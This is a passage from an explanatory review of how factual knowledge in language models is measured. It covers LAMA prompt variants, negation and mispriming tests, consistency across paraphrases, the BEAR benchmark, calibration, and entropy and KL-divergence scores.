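| Predictable from examples (10,546) | 41.5 | 47.0 | 68.2 | 75.6 |
| Other facts (23,493) | 24.3 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 33.0 |

AutoPrompt's gain of 11.1 points shrinks to 2.4 on the facts in the last row, while OptiPrompt keeps 8.7 of its 17.5 points. The original templates therefore missed some of the models' knowledge, but much less than the overall scores suggest. Jiang and colleagues also found a smaller gain when they counted every answer equally. Their best combination of prompts then improved BERT-large by only 5.0 points, compared with 11.6 on the usual measure.

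Religion shows both effects. The most common religion is correct for 254 of the 473 people in the test, and these are the facts that the classifiers and control networks could predict. A paraphrase of the template raised BERT-base's accuracy on these facts from 0% to 80.7%, which could be little more than a tendency to name that religion. Accuracy on the other 219 people rose from 1.4% to 35.6%, which is hard to explain unless the original template had failed to elicit some of the model's knowledge.

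Readable prompts can also raise a model's score by steering it toward answers that are common in the test. BERT-base answered "bishop" 9.5% of the time when the prompt said "has the position of ___" and 50.9% of the time when it said "has the position of a ___", although only 27.3% of the people in the test were bishops. For the relation "work location", Cao and colleagues found that BERT-large got 11.0% right with LAMA's prompt "[X] used to work in [Y]" and 40.3% with the mined prompt "[X] was born in [Y]", which states a different fact.

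They attribute the improvement to fit, since the prompt-only distribution for "was born in" is much closer to the answer key for workplaces, with a KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) of 2.2 instead of 19.1. Fit alone cannot explain a score of 40.3%, though, because no single city is correct nearly that often. The subject must also affect the prediction, perhaps because BERT associates a person with a city and uses that association for both birthplace and workplace. The original template also did better with BERT-base, scoring 29.8% in Zhong and colleagues' test, so the difference is not always so large.

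*Give Me the Facts!*, a 2023 survey of this kind of test, still describes it as unclear whether optimised prompts retrieve more of a model's knowledge or add knowledge of their own. Some individual answers show that a score may not reflect knowledge. For "Snowdon is located in ___", LAMA's expected answer is a continent. OptiPrompt led BERT to answer "Antarctica", the most common answer in the data. The original template led it to answer "Wales", which is true but counts as an error.

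### Negation and misleading words

In one test in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) inserted "not" into LAMA's templates. A model that understands the sentence should then change its answer, but BERT-large kept the same top answer for 45.0% of the many-to-one facts in T-REx and 54.2% of the many-to-many facts. The version of ELMo trained on 5.5 billion words kept it for 89.4% and 80.5%. In some cases the negation made the original answer more likely. For example, BERT-large gave "fly" a probability of about 61% after "Birds can" and about 74% after "Birds cannot".

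It did better on the capital relations, where only 22.7% of the top answers stayed the same. For "The capital of [X] is not ___", it tended to predict plausible words like "listed" or "known".

Ignoring "not" is a failure of language understanding and doesn't necessarily show that a model lacks the positive fact. Nearly any word makes a true ending for "The theory of relativity was not developed by ___", and people seldom write such sentences, so a model has little to learn from. To test whether more examples would help, Kassner and Schütze trained a BERT from scratch on an artificial language with equal numbers of positive and negative statements about 200 subjects. It reproduced about 90% of the statements it had seen but got only about 20% of new ones right. After further training to distinguish true sentences from false ones, it made no errors on new statements. BERT's design can therefore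 represent negation, but the model did not learn to do so by predicting missing words.

Their other test puts a wrong word in front of the statement, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". They called this *mispriming*, after the psychological experiments in which one word influences the response to the next. They used only questions that BERT-large had answered correctly, so its accuracy started at 100%. The table shows how many percentage points it lost with different kinds of inserted word.

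| Inserted before "Munich is located in ___" | Capitals (T-REx) | Many-to-one facts (T-REx) | Birthplaces (Google-RE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random word ("Dinosaurs?") | 12.7 | 22.1 | 11.7 |
| The answer to a different question ("Somalia?") | 20.6 | 48.3 | 44.7 |
| A wrong answer that BERT had ranked highly ("Prussia?") | 30.1 | 59.9 | 99.5 |
| The same wrong answer, then 20 neutral sentences | 28.1 | 41.2 | 98.4 |

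Almost all of the correct birthplace predictions became wrong when a misleading word was placed in front of the sentence. Without one, BERT-large gave Moscow, the correct answer, about 30% and Kiev about 20% as the birthplace of Anatoly Alexine. With "Kiev?" in front, Kiev rose to nearly 100% and Moscow dropped to about 0.2%. By contrast, about 70% of the correct capitals stayed correct even with the most misleading word. Capitals are also the hardest facts to guess, so both kinds of evidence indicate that BERT's knowledge of capitals is its most secure.

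Kassner and Schütze took the results to mean that BERT matches patterns more than it recalls facts. They expected people to ignore the extra word. But a word that has just appeared in a text often appears again, so training a model to fill gaps is likely to make it favour such words. The test therefore measures how strongly a fact is stored relative to that tendency, and a model that fails may still have stored the fact weakly.

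### Examples in the prompt

Words placed before the question can also help a model answer it. Adolphs and colleagues argued that a single template understates what a model knows because the template is often ambiguous. Rodmarton is an English village, but "Rodmarton is a ___" could end in many ways, and BERT-large's top answer was "farmer", with a probability of 3.9%. When the researchers put "Nantmor is a village" in front, BERT-large answered "village" with a probability of 75.5%.

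With ten such examples before each question, the model's score on T-REx rose from 32.5% to 44.8%, slightly above the best combination of mined prompts. Adolphs and colleagues did not train anything, so the concern about prompts that learn from example facts does not apply in the same way. The largest gains were on vague relations such as "is a" and "is located in". They concluded that language models contain more factual knowledge than researchers had assumed.

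The examples may help less than this suggests. Cao and colleagues studied the same technique and found that examples mainly help BERT identify the type of answer required. When they ranked the correct answer only against others of its type, such as other cities, adding examples raised or lowered its rank more or less at random. An example therefore helps when the type is itself the answer, as with "village" for Rodmarton, but for a birthplace it only rules out words that are not places.

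Some of the gain may also come from copying. Adolphs and colleagues got their best results with examples about similar subjects, and similar subjects often share an answer, as Nantmor and Rodmarton do. Mispriming shows that BERT readily repeats a word it has just seen. For BERT-base on many-to-one relations, ten randomly chosen examples raised the score from 32.4% to 37.9%, and ten similar ones raised it to 41.7%. The extra 3.8 points could come from repeated answers, although similar examples might also make the question clearer.

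Adding examples to the prompt lowered some scores. BERT-large's score fell from 74.5% to 68.7% on the capital relations, where the template was already clear, and from 10.5% to 7.0% on Google-RE. Adolphs and colleagues suspect that BERT had been guessing places of birth and death from people's names and that the examples interfered with this guessing, in which case the lower Google-RE score is a better measure of BERT's factual knowledge.

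### The same question in other words

A fairer test of wording changes the phrasing but keeps the meaning. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel for this purpose. It contains 328 templates for 38 of LAMA's relations, about nine per relation, which experts collected and checked by hand. A model should give the same answer for "Homeland originally aired on ___" and "Homeland premiered on ___". The researchers let models choose only among the answers that occur for the relation, to exclude irrelevant words such as "TV".

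*Consistency* is the share of template pairs for which the model gives the same answer, whether or not it is correct. A relation with n templates has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If the model answers "Showtime" for three of four templates and "NBC" for the fourth, only three of the six pairs agree, so one differing answer lowers consistency from 100% to 50%.

BERT-large had a consistency of 61.1% on the 31 relations that should have a single answer. It got 48.1% of the facts right with LAMA's original templates. By the every-phrasing standard, 29.5% of the facts count as known, because BERT-large got them right with every template. By the some-context standard, 65.7% do, because it got them right with at least one.

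High consistency alone does not show knowledge, since a program that always gives the most common answer is perfectly consistent. Even for facts it never got right, BERT-large gave the same answer to both templates in 48.1% of pairs, compared with 65.2% for facts it got right at least once.

Some of the inconsistency came from the test. Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) found in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* that ParaRel listed both Sony and Nintendo as the maker of the SNES-CD. It also listed both Glasgow and Scotland as birthplaces, so a model that gave one and then the other counted as contradicting itself. Some templates produced odd English such as "died at Edinburgh". The researchers removed the duplicate entries and tested newer models on the remaining 30 relations.

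Accuracy improved much more than consistency from BERT-large to LLaMA-65B, which has roughly 200 times as many parameters. Accuracy rose from 48% to 75%, while consistency rose from 60% to 71%. The share of facts answered correctly with every template rose from 29% to 43%. Atlas, which is much smaller than LLaMA-65B and looks up Wikipedia passages before it answers, reached a consistency of 74%. Atlas was still inconsistent when it had relevant text, so inconsistency does not always mean that a model lacks the fact.

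Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, repeated the wording test on 13 models, the newest of which, GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family, date from 2025. They used complete questions with free-text answers, including 1,129 from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and automatic checks removed those that changed the meaning. Human annotators reviewed a sample and judged that 92% to 98% of the pairs had the same meaning. The researchers turned off random sampling, so any change in an answer came from the wording.

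Rewording the questions hardly changed average scores. GPT-4.1 got 38.3% of the original SimpleQA questions right and averaged 37.4% over all the wordings, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. But for 29.7% of the questions, its grade (correct, incorrect or not attempted) was not the same on every wording. One wording is therefore enough to estimate a model's overall score on such a test, but it is weak evidence about whether the model knows a particular fact. Calderon and colleagues also varied the phrasing of questions in 2026 and did not find an effect.

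When a model answers at least one wording of a question correctly, Faghih and colleagues interpret this as a sign that it has the knowledge but cannot reliably recall it. To recover some of this knowledge, they had seven models paraphrase each question before answering. Six got more SimpleQA questions right, but most of the six also gave many more wrong answers, because they declined less often. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while the share of wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. Much of that improvement could come from extra guessing. GPT-4.1 gives better evidence of recovered knowledge, since its correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8% and its wrong ones only from 50.0% to 50.2%.

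## Later probes that compare whole statements

Most of LAMA's critics changed its prompts or its facts but kept its format, in which a model fills a gap with a single token. That format excludes any fact whose answer the model splits into several tokens. Wiland and colleagues calculated that, for RoBERTa-base, this removes an average of 63% of the facts in each T-REx relation, with losses of 90% for countries' capitals and 100% for the instruments musicians play. LAMA also handles questions with several correct answers badly, puts causal models at a disadvantage, covers only English and doesn't account for dates. From 2020, several groups built probes without one or more of these restrictions.

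### Longer answers, other languages and changing facts

*KAMEL* (2022) tests causal models, which can write answers of any length. It has 200 test questions for each of 234 Wikidata relations, and some of the answers are numbers or lists. Each question follows up to ten solved examples that show the required format. The scoring program accepts every name that Wikidata lists for an answer, such as "USA" for the United States. It scores lists by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's answers that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct answers that the model gives). For example, the answer key lists five languages that Natalie Portman speaks. A model that names three of them and adds Italian, which is not in the key, has a precision of 75%, a recall of 60% and an F1 of 67%.

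The best model on KAMEL, Meta's OPT-13B, scored an F1 of 17.6%. With the same procedure, it scored 52.9% on LAMA and 24.0% on KAMEL's questions about the relations LAMA covers, so most of the gap comes from the choice of facts. LAMA's single-token answers are mostly common names, whereas many of KAMEL's questions are about places such as small municipalities. Guessing still helps on KAMEL, where always giving the most common answer for a relation scores 9.7%. OPT-13B's best relation was animal breed, at 93%, because most of the animals are thoroughbred racehorses. On questions with three or more answers, F1 was only 1% to 5%, but this may understate the models' knowledge. The examples were chosen at random and often had only one answer, so they did not always show that a list was expected.

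*X-FACTR* (Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) used cloze statements in 23 languages, with rules for grammatical gender and case. Its program tried gaps of one token, two tokens and so on, and kept the completion in which the masked model was most confident. Accuracy stayed below 15% even in English and Spanish, and below 5% in languages such as Marathi and Yoruba. The models recalled almost half of the facts they got right in only one language. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, but the result suggests that a test in a single language misses part of what a multilingual model has stored.

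*Multilingual LAMA* (Kassner, Dufter and Schütze, 2021) translated LAMA's facts into 53 languages to create mLAMA. The model ranks only the answers that occur for the relation in question, such as cities for birthplaces, instead of filling the gap with any word. This raised average accuracy on answers of several tokens from 3% to 17%, partly because there are fewer wrong answers to choose from. The language of the question also affected the answer. When multilingual BERT was asked where various things were created, its most frequent answer was Germany in German, Italy in Italian, the Netherlands in Dutch and Japan in English. Taking the most common answer across languages gave 41.1% accuracy, compared with 35.0% for English alone.

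TempLAMA, introduced in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021), adds dates to its queries. It has 50,310 queries, each for a particular year from 2010 to 2020, covering nine relations whose answers often change. For example, the answer to "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___" is Real Madrid for 2012 and Juventus for 2019. The researchers trained versions of Google's T5 model on news from 2010 to 2018 and scored their answers for that period, giving partial credit for overlapping words. A version trained with the year of each article scored 29.6%, and one trained without it scored 28.1%. The version without dates often named whoever had been more prominent in the news.

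A model can do well on TempLAMA without using the year. According to *Towards Benchmarking and Improving the Temporal Reasoning Capability of Large Language Models* (2023), the subject's most frequent answer is correct for 71% of the questions. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) still uses the dataset, but avoids this problem by keeping only cases in which a model demonstrably uses the year.

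### How BEAR ranks statements

None of these probes compares causal and masked models on equal terms. Wiland and colleagues, at Humboldt University in Berlin, designed BEAR for this purpose in 2024. For each fact, their program inserts every answer option into the template, which produces a set of complete sentences that differ only in the answer. It computes the log-likelihood of each sentence, and the model gets the point if the true sentence has the highest. Ranking the sentences amounts to ranking the answers, because

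log p(answer | template) = log p(answer, template) − log p(template)

and the last term is the same for every option.

In the Ugandan example, the Kampala sentence ranks first, so the model gets the point. The softmax function converts the four log-likelihoods into shares of 64.7% for Kampala, 26.3% for Bandar Seri Begawan, 7.2% for Thimphu and 1.8% for Buenos Aires, which can serve as the model's confidence in each option. BEAR's score doesn't use these shares, so the model would earn the same point if Kampala came first with a share of 30%.

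Scoring whole sentences also removes the need to put the answer last for causal models. In "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", where the answer is "Kampala", the probability a causal model gives to "Uganda" after "Kampala" is part of the sentence's score. Wiland and colleagues also tried scoring only the answer's tokens, which takes less computation, but accuracy fell significantly.

For masked models, BEAR uses a pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL). The standard version, which hides only one token at a time, is the one in *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) by Julian Salazar and colleagues:

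PLL = Σ log p(token | all other tokens in the sentence)

Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, found that hiding one token at a time overrates words that a model splits into pieces. BERT splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir". When only "so" is hidden, the other two pieces make it easy to predict, so a word that is surprising in its sentence still gets a high score. They correct this by also hiding the later pieces of the same word. BERT then predicts "so" without seeing "uven" or "ir", and "uven" without seeing "ir". BEAR uses this version, although it made no significant difference to BEAR's results when the researchers summed the token scores.

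Summing does put long names at a disadvantage, and Kassner and colleagues had averaged over the tokens for mLAMA. Wiland and colleagues reuse "souvenir" to explain why averaging can be worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a causal model gives its three pieces log probabilities of −7, −2 and −0.1, and gives the single token "gift" −4. The sums are −9.1 and −4, so "gift" is far more probable. The averages are about −3.0 and −4, so averaging ranks "souvenir" first. Its last piece is almost certain once the first two are there, which raises the average without making the word any more suitable.

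Averaging also gave lower accuracy than summing on BEAR. The sum's advantage is unlikely to come from favouring short answers that happen to be common, as it could in most tests. Every option for a relation in BEAR is correct equally often, so a general preference for short names does not improve accuracy.

How much a model appears to forget also depends on whether it ranks a fixed set of options or fills an open gap. Ploner, Wiland and colleagues (2024), in *LM-Pub-Quiz*, trained BERT-base further on scientific abstracts and tested it on T-REx while doing so. Its accuracy fell much more when it filled an open gap than when it ranked statements. By the end, its top three words after "The native language of Marie Curie is" were "considered", "discussed" and "presented". BERT had adopted the style of the abstracts, and the open-gap test made this look like a loss of knowledge.

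### A balanced set of facts

To build BEAR, Wiland and colleagues started from KAMEL's 234 relations and removed two thirds by hand. They dropped relations whose answers change often, such as a person's residence, or are often incomplete in Wikidata, such as the materials in an object. BEAR therefore leaves out the changing facts and long lists of answers that TempLAMA and KAMEL, respectively, were built to test.

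From the remaining relations, the benchmark excludes facts whose subject gives away the answer, such as the maker of the Apple Watch. It also balances the answers, much as LAMA-UHN and WIKI-UNI had done separately for these two problems. The large version has 40,916 items from 78 relations. The standard version has 7,731 items from 60 relations, with three templates per relation. In 46 of these relations, several subjects share an answer and the model chooses from at most 25 options. The other 14 are one-to-one, with up to 60 options. In a check of 100 items from the large version, 11% had more than one correct answer among the options, compared with 35% for T-REx.

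Because the answers are balanced, a model loses points for favouring some of them. Ploner and colleagues found that RoBERTa-base favours South America and Antarctica when asked which continent something is on, and it got 45% of these questions right. The same bias would have helped it on LAMA, which includes many places in Antarctica.

### Scores in 2024

Wiland and colleagues tested 22 models, of which the table shows eleven. Each score is the average over the three templates.

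| Model | Parameters | Type | BEAR score, in % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 13 billion | causal | 66.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | causal | 65.4 |
| Gemma 2B | 2 billion | causal | 51.5 |
| OPT-30B | 30 billion | causal | 47.9 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.3 billion | causal | 31.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6 billion | causal | 26.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | masked | 21.5 |
| BERT-base | 109 million | masked | 18.4 |
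| OPT-125M | 125 million | causal | 16.4 |
| GPT-2 | 137 million | causal | 13.5 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-base | 279 million | masked | 11.4 |
| Random choice | – | – | 4.7 |

Larger models did better within every family, although BERT-large was only 1.5 points ahead of BERT-base. Size mattered less across families. Gemma 2B, released in 2024, beat OPT-30B, which came out two years earlier and has fifteen times as many parameters. Apart from the two multilingual XLM-RoBERTa models, which were among the weakest, masked models did slightly better than causal models of the same size.

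To check that BEAR measures what a model has learned from its training text, the researchers tested BioGPT, which has GPT-2's design but was trained only on biomedical abstracts. BioGPT scored 10.8% and its larger version 13.6%, while comparable GPT-2 models scored 19.0% and 26.2%. These lower scores support BEAR's validity, but BioGPT still scored more than twice the chance level, even though its training text would have contained little about films or football clubs. A few points on BEAR may therefore come from loose associations between words.

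The reported overall scores varied by at most 1.3 points across templates, but the choice of template mattered much more for single relations. BERT-base matched capitals to countries correctly in 63% of cases with "is the capital of" and in 65% with "serves as the capital of", but in only 20% with "has its governmental seat in". Far too few governments sit outside the capital to explain the difference. Llama 2 showed no such drop.

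### Whether confidence matches accuracy

Users also need to know which of a model's answers to trust. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, January 2026) used BEAR to test *calibration*, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 65% of the answers it gives with 65% confidence are correct. The paper tested 21 causal and 8 masked models with up to 12 billion parameters, and increased the number of templates per relation to five.

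They compared several ways of calculating confidence, of which three matter most:

- *Base confidence* is the share of the top-ranked option, which is 64.7% for Kampala.
- *Margin confidence* subtracts the share of the runner-up, which leaves 38.4%.
- *Average confidence* adds up the base confidence from the templates that led to the final answer and divides by five. If Kampala won on four templates with 64.7% each and was the final answer, the result would be 51.8%.

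To measure the error, the researchers sorted a model's answers by confidence and divided them into 20 groups of equal size. They then averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. They regard a gap below 10 percentage points as good calibration.

| Model | Accuracy, in % | Gap with base confidence | Gap with margin confidence | Gap with average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
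| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.2 | 8.6 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 53.9 | 19.3 | 11.7 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 51.0 | 11.4 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| OPT-6.7B | 42.8 | 15.4 | 6.9 | 2.4 |
| BERT-base | 18.1 | 45.4 | 29.5 | 21.8 |
| OPT-125M | 15.6 | 29.9 | 15.3 | 11.6 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-base | 11.2 | 58.5 | 42.7 | 27.4 |

Most models were overconfident by the base measure. BERT-base was right about 18% of the time, and its 45-point gap between confidence and accuracy implies an average confidence of roughly 60%. Averaging confidence across templates gave the best results overall, which Kissling and colleagues say is because it accounts for answers that change with the wording. Counting how many templates agreed worked much worse.

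Some of the improvement may be less meaningful than it looks. Margin confidence is always lower than base confidence, so it will usually help an overconfident model even if it separates right answers from wrong ones no better than base confidence does. When calculating average confidence, the researchers keep the answer with the lowest base confidence if the templates disagree. This makes the final answer more likely to be wrong, so a low confidence is more appropriate.

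Some evidence suggests that the measure helps identify errors. With Gemma 7B, discarding every answer with an average confidence below 10% raised accuracy on the rest by about 15 points and removed less than 30% of the questions. Short-answer tests instead rely on the model to decline to answer.

Masked models were worse calibrated than causal models of similar accuracy. GPT-2 medium and BERT-base both got about 18% right, but their Brier scores with average confidence were 0.110 and 0.205 respectively. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Kissling and colleagues suspect the pseudo-log-likelihood is the cause, because it does not correspond to a real probability. The difference may therefore come more from the scoring method than from the models themselves.

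Calibration also depended on the number of options. Adding options considerably reduced the error for the smallest causal models, while the error for larger causal models and masked models levelled off after 15 to 20 options. On FACTOR, a dataset with only four options per question, the average gap for causal models was 47.5 points, compared with 21.3 on BEAR. When the researchers cut BEAR's one-to-one questions to five options, models with the same accuracy had nearly the same gap on both datasets. A model's calibration on one test is therefore weak evidence of how far to trust its confidence elsewhere.

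The researchers also added expressions of confidence to the statements, as in "Balach Marri possibly died in Afghanistan". "Possibly" tended to reduce overconfidence, while phrases such as "I'm 25% confident that" had weaker and less consistent effects. Almost all of these additions lowered accuracy, by as much as 15 points for Gemma 7B.

### What limits the scores

Ranking statements requires the probability of every token in a supplied text. Companies that offer their models only through an online service usually don't provide these probabilities, so both studies used models with downloadable parameters, which excluded the strongest current models. Chat training may also affect the results. Gemma 3 12B, a chat version, scored 53.9% in the table, while the older and smaller Gemma 7B, without chat training, scored 62.4%. The newer model may store fewer of these facts, or chat training may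 have changed the probabilities it assigns to plain sentences.

The wrong options, or distractors, partly determine the score. Llama 2 13B scored 66.9% on the standard version of BEAR and 42.0% on the large one, which has more options per question and less familiar subjects. The models ranked in nearly the same order on both versions. BEAR is therefore better suited to comparing models than to estimating what share of facts a model knows.

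The form of a name can also affect the ranking. Llama 2 13B ranked "iOS is developed by Google" above the same sentence with "Apple Inc.", with shares of 42% and 34%. The model probably does connect iOS with Apple, and the formal company name may have lowered the correct sentence's score. Kauf and Ivanova warn that a word can also score lower simply because it has synonyms that share its probability.

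BEAR also covers only subjects with Wikipedia articles in many languages and, in the standard version, at least 10,000 page views between 2016 and 2023. The researchers set these limits to avoid facts that appear only in an encyclopedia, but they acknowledge that models trained on Wikipedia probably still have an advantage. When Ploner and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base and GPT-2 further on Wikipedia articles, scientific abstracts or old books, the Wikipedia articles raised BEAR scores the most.

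## Entropy and divergence as measures of knowledge of a single fact

Suppose one model gives "Kampala" a probability of 90% after "The capital of Uganda is", while another gives it 20% and every other word less. Both models rank Kampala first, so both score 1 on a rank-based measure like LAMA's P@1. But the second model would usually give a different answer if it sampled words according to their probabilities. Information theory, the mathematical study of uncertainty, offers measures that use the probabilities themselves.

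### Surprisal, entropy and KL divergence

The *surprisal* of an answer is the negative logarithm of its probability:

surprisal(a) = −log p(a)

With natural logarithms, the unit of surprisal is the nat. Kampala has a surprisal of 0.11 nats at a probability of 90%, 1.61 nats at 20%, and zero at 100%.

*Entropy* is the average surprisal of all possible answers, weighted by their probabilities:

H(P) = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

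Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. With three possible answers, it ranges from 0, when one answer has all the probability, to 1.10 nats, when all three are equally likely. Probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% give 0.39 nats, whichever answer has the 90%.

*KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ p(a) log (p(a) / q(a))

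It is zero if P and Q are identical and positive otherwise, with no upper limit. Swapping P and Q usually changes the result.

### Telling a model what it may already know

*Measuring and Modifying Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Pezeshkpour, 2023) bases two scores on the idea that telling a model a fact it already knows should barely change its predictions. Pezeshkpour records the model's probabilities for the missing word before (P) and after (Q) supplying the fact.

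entropy score = H(P) − H(Q)

KL score = KL(P‖Q)

Values near zero suggest that the model knew the fact, and a higher KL score means less knowledge. (The paper prints a minus sign in front of the KL sum, which must be a slip, since its published scores are positive.)

In an invented example, the only possible answers are Kampala, Entebbe and Jinja. The model first gives them 5%, 90% and 5%. After learning the fact, it gives them 90%, 5% and 5%. The entropy is 0.39 nats both times, so the entropy score is zero, as if the model had known the capital all along. The KL score registers the change:

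0.05 log(0.05/0.90) + 0.90 log(0.90/0.05) + 0.05 log(0.05/0.05) = −0.14 + 2.60 + 0 = 2.46 nats

The table compares this model with three others.

| Invented model | Before (Kampala, Entebbe, Jinja) | After | Entropy score | KL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the capital | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Has no idea | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Is confidently wrong, then corrects itself | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0 | 2.46 |
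| Is confidently wrong and stays wrong | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The KL score separates the first three models, but gives the last one the same perfect score as the first.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

Pezeshkpour supplied facts in two ways. The first was to put the fact in the prompt, as in "Barack Obama is married to Michelle Obama. Barack Obama is married to ___". The second was *fine-tuning*, which means training the model further, in this case on the fact itself. Fine-tuning changes what the model has stored, so it fits the idea behind the measure better, but it takes more computation than prompting and may be impossible with a closed model.

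Pezeshkpour tested whether prompting could replace fine-tuning by applying both to BERT and T5, using 100 facts for each relation in LAMA. The two methods' scores correlated strongly, especially for T5. Most of the facts on which they disagreed had a place or a language as the answer, as in "has capital" and "has official language". Pezeshkpour concluded that prompting is not a good substitute for fine-tuning on these relations.

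The comparison doesn't show which method measures knowledge better, and fine-tuning can have side effects. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, compared 66 pairs of base and fine-tuned models on general text and found a median KL divergence of 0.40 bits per byte. The fine-tuned models had much more additional training than a single fact requires. Even so, some of the change after fine-tuning on one fact may come from learning the sentence pattern rather than the fact.

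Both scores require the probability of every word in the vocabulary, but closed models provide probabilities for at most the few most likely words. Pezeshkpour's approximation keeps the k most likely words from both the before and after distributions and adds one entry for the rest of the vocabulary. It spreads any missing probability evenly over the entries that have no value.

Suppose k is 2. The top words are Entebbe (50%) and Kampala (30%) before the model receives the fact, and Kampala (90%) and Jinja (4%) afterwards. The remaining 20% before is split equally between Jinja and the extra entry, and the remaining 6% afterwards is split equally between Entebbe and the extra entry. The KL score is then 1.29. But if Entebbe's true probability afterwards was 0.1%, with 5.9% for the extra entry, the score should have been 2.92. The error is large because KL divergence is very sensitive to small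 values of Q, which are the ones that must be guessed in this approximation.

### A test with an assumed answer key

Nobody knows exactly how well BERT knows a given fact, so Pezeshkpour created a set of facts for which it should be clear which ones a model knows better. Pezeshkpour took facts that the models had ranked badly, cut more and more words from the sentences, fine-tuned the models on what was left, and tested them on the full sentences. The paper illustrates the cuts with invented couples, from "John is married to [Niki]" to "Mark married to [Emma]", "Liam to [Ava]", "William [Sophia]" and just "Noah". The model should know the most about John's marriage and less about each one after it. The table shows how often each measure put a pair of facts in the expected order.

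| Correct pairs, in % | BERT | T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the correct answer | 51.6 | 30.9 |
| Entropy score | 72.2 | 66.4 |
| KL score | 74.5 | 67.8 |

Both new scores did far better than rank, and KL divergence did slightly better than entropy. Rank got only 30.9% for T5, where a coin toss would get 50%, probably because it cannot order two facts when the correct answer ranks first for both. The surprisal of the correct answer would break nearly all such ties, but the paper doesn't test it. The experiment therefore shows that probabilities contain more information than ranks, but not that entropy or KL divergence improves on the probability of the correct answer.

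The expected order is also an assumption, because "William [Sophia]" might link the two names as firmly as a whole sentence would. Since the test sentences match the uncut training sentences word for word, a score could also succeed by measuring how familiar the wording is.

*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses a firmer baseline. The researchers trained models on biographies of invented people and tested them on new biographies of the same people, so memorising sentences would not help. The baseline is the average surprisal of a model that has learned only how common each answer is, which equals the entropy of the answers. If birthplaces are spread evenly over 100 cities, this entropy is 4.61 nats. A model with a lower average surprisal must have learned something about individual people. The method works only for models that researchers train themselves, and it measures knowledge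 across many people, not of a single fact.

### Mixed results on hallucinations

Pezeshkpour also tried to predict *hallucinations*, meaning false statements in generated text, expecting that models mostly get facts wrong when they know them less well. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, and Google's FLAN-T5 each wrote one paragraph about each of 500 well-known people and things. A classifier then sorted 5,175 facts about them by whether the paragraph stated the fact correctly, got it wrong or left it out. When human raters checked the classifier, 82% of the hallucinations it had identified in InstructGPT's paragraphs were real, as were 81% of those in FLAN-T5's.

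For some relations, KL scores were lower for facts the model stated correctly, as expected. InstructGPT's average score was 1.34 for birthplaces it stated correctly and 2.50 for those it got wrong. For citizenship the order was reversed, with averages of 2.00 for correct statements and 0.58 for wrong ones. Pezeshkpour observed that such reversals mostly involved places and called the results promising.

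The published averages are less encouraging. InstructGPT had both correct and hallucinated facts for 20 relations, and the hallucinated facts had the higher average KL score in only 9 of them. For FLAN-T5, it was 10 out of 17. Because this is only about half the relations, the score is not much use as a warning of hallucination, although it may work for particular relations.

### When a model copies or ignores the prompt

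If the fact is in the prompt, the model may simply repeat it, as BERT did with the misleading words in Kassner and Schütze's tests. The probabilities the model assigns before the fact is added still reflect what it knew, but Pezeshkpour's KL score also depends on how thoroughly the model copies the fact from the prompt.

A model might start with 90% on Kampala and 5% on each of the other two towns. If the prompt raises Kampala to 99.8% and leaves the others with 0.1% each, the KL score is 0.30. If it raises Kampala to 99.998% and leaves the others with 0.001% each, the score is 0.76, even though the model's knowledge before the prompt was the same. The second score is not far below that of the model with no knowledge of the answer.

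*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) uses the opposite order, KL(Q‖P), which largely avoids this problem. The two cases then score 0.10 and 0.11. If the model copies the answer with complete certainty, KL(Q‖P) equals the surprisal of the correct answer before the prompt, so it can be calculated from that answer's probability alone.

A model that ignores the prompt creates the opposite error, as in the last row of the table of invented models. Pezeshkpour found real cases in which InstructGPT and FLAN-T5 did not have the right answer among their top five even though the prompt had just stated it. About 80% of these cases concerned places or languages. A score near zero is therefore good evidence of knowledge only if the model's original answer was also right.

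Du and colleagues controlled for copying by giving models many different statements about both real and invented people and things. A model that only copied would be equally easy to sway about both. Pythia 6.9B, an open model, was significantly harder to sway about the real ones in 73 of 122 relations when it answered open questions, and in 61 when it answered yes-no questions. Familiarity therefore makes a difference, but the effect is too unreliable to show whether a model knows a particular fact. The number of times a subject and its answer appeared close together in the training text correlated at only −0.23 with how easily the model changed its predictions.

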